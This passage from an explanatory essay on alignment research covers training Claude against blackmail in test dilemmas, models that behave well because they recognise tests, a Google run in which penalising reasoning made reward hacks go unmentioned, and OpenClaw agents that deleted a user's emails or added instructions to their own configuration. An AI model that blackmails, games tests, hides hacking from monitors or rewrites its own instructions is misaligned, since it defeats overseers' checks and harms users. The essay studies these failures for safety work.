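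Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas much like the test, in all of which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the training responses also discussed the model's values and the ethics of the situation, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data of this kind.

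In a very different set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

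The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider direct training on a test risky, because it can improve the test result without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere by much.

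They think the original failures came from gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its earlier training text, including science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail.

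Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different sets of documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. The alignment examples were consistent with several values, which is the unidentifiability that Hubinger and colleagues described. The researchers exploited it by using the documents to influence which value a model learned.

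These results are encouraging about what good data can do, but the training did not fully give the model the intended character. After learning about the constitution, models still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5. They also had to try many versions of their data, and they could recognise the good ones only because they had tests that didn't resemble the training.

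A good score on a misalignment test may not show that a model is aligned. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests, partly because it had recognised that they were tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is like the candidates in the selection example that no test exposes. It may have learned that situations of this type call for good behaviour, without having a hidden long-term goal.

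Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. They also don't regard Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the current tests as a guarantee.

### A penalty that taught concealment

A result from Google shows how selection can make a method of inspection less reliable. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacks (solutions that earn reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses what followed.

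*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report as finding that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. By that measure, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46 while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty did much more to hide hacking than to reduce it.

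This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Training made certain words less likely, and hacking without those words still earned reward, so the model needn't have intended to conceal anything. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

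### From one loop to two

The Google result should apply more strongly to an outer loop. If designers reject every learner whose reasoning mentions a wrong goal, they would favour learners without such a goal, but also update rules and architectures that produce learners whose reasoning doesn't reveal it. The damage in a single loop is limited to one model, whereas every learner trained with the selected rule could inherit the tendency not to reveal a wrong goal.

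Once an outer loop selects on a test, that test is part of the outer criterion, so designers need other tests that the search never uses. An automatic search can try thousands of variants, which makes it easier to find one that passes a test for the wrong reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from training data that looked unlike the test. A designer could apply the same standard and give credit to a reward function or learning rule only if learners trained with it also behaved well in situations unlike those the search had used.

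Explanations and stories may work less well on learners that start from scratch. They work on a model already trained on a great deal of human text, which gives it some concept of honesty or blackmail. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits code around such a model, so its designers could start with a better-behaved one. A learner that begins with random weights in a simulated world has no such concepts and could not understand a document about good character.

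It is also uncertain how well good behaviour would survive a long search. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used environments meant to make the model harmless. Shao and colleagues found that their models gradually became less safe when trained on programming problems the models had invented. An outer loop that scores only performance is more like the second case. The loop would probably have to keep testing for a disposition to preserve it.

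### Guidance that has to keep up with the search

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this testing can never be finished in an open-ended system. They call a system open-ended if its products are both learnable and novel to an observer. Products are learnable if seeing more of them helps the observer predict later ones. They are novel if, however much the observer has seen, some later product will be harder to predict than an earlier one.

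A safety check relies on what the observer knows at the time. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a product $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm that is acceptable. A check can then fail in this way:

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon,\qquad t<t'<t^*$$

In the formula, the product at time $t'$ is acceptable, but a later one is not. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a certificate for today's agents doesn't cover their successors, and that guidance which once worked may stop working as agents and environments change. The formula describes such a failure but doesn't show that it must happen. A search could keep producing surprising but harmless melodies forever. They acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment.

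The selection example shows why renewing tests matters when inherited goals can change. Suppose all learners start with the right objective, and at each outer step 1 per cent of the offspring of such learners acquire a wrong one. Without testing, half the population has a wrong objective after about 69 steps. If every step includes a new test that exposes wrong objectives with probability 0.2, the share of learners with a wrong objective settles at about 4 per cent. If the learners then outgrow the tests, so that each test exposes a wrong objective with probability only 0.01, that share rises to half within another 100 steps.

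Sheth and colleagues point to early signs of such drift in OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent was told to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program compressed it and lost this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but both cases show that an agent's instructions can disappear or change while it runs.

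Proposals include limiting how much may change from one product to the next, keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, and using monitors that need little compute to pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. Another proposal is to use overseers that evolve along with the system. These could keep up with new behaviour, but they would again raise the question of who checks the overseers, and an overseer whose standards drifted along with the agents' would not detect the problem.

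Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must harm the third. They illustrate this with OpenClaw's growth. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had over 300,000 users and a public collection of more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This example shows that a system can grow faster than people can make it safe, but it doesn't show that this always happens. A better monitor could make a search safer at the same speed and level of novelty. Until such monitors exist, though, slowing the search gives people more time to write new tests before the old ones stop working.

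Some researchers reply that open-ended search can improve safety because it produces varied and difficult tests, or that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. Sheth and colleagues agree that the search can improve safety but think it can also produce failures that are harder to predict. They also argue that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long and loosely constrained search. They don't want a general halt to research on open-ended systems. They would allow more freedom in art and games, and restrict exploration more tightly in areas such as robotics and drug discovery, where a failure could be severe or irreversible.
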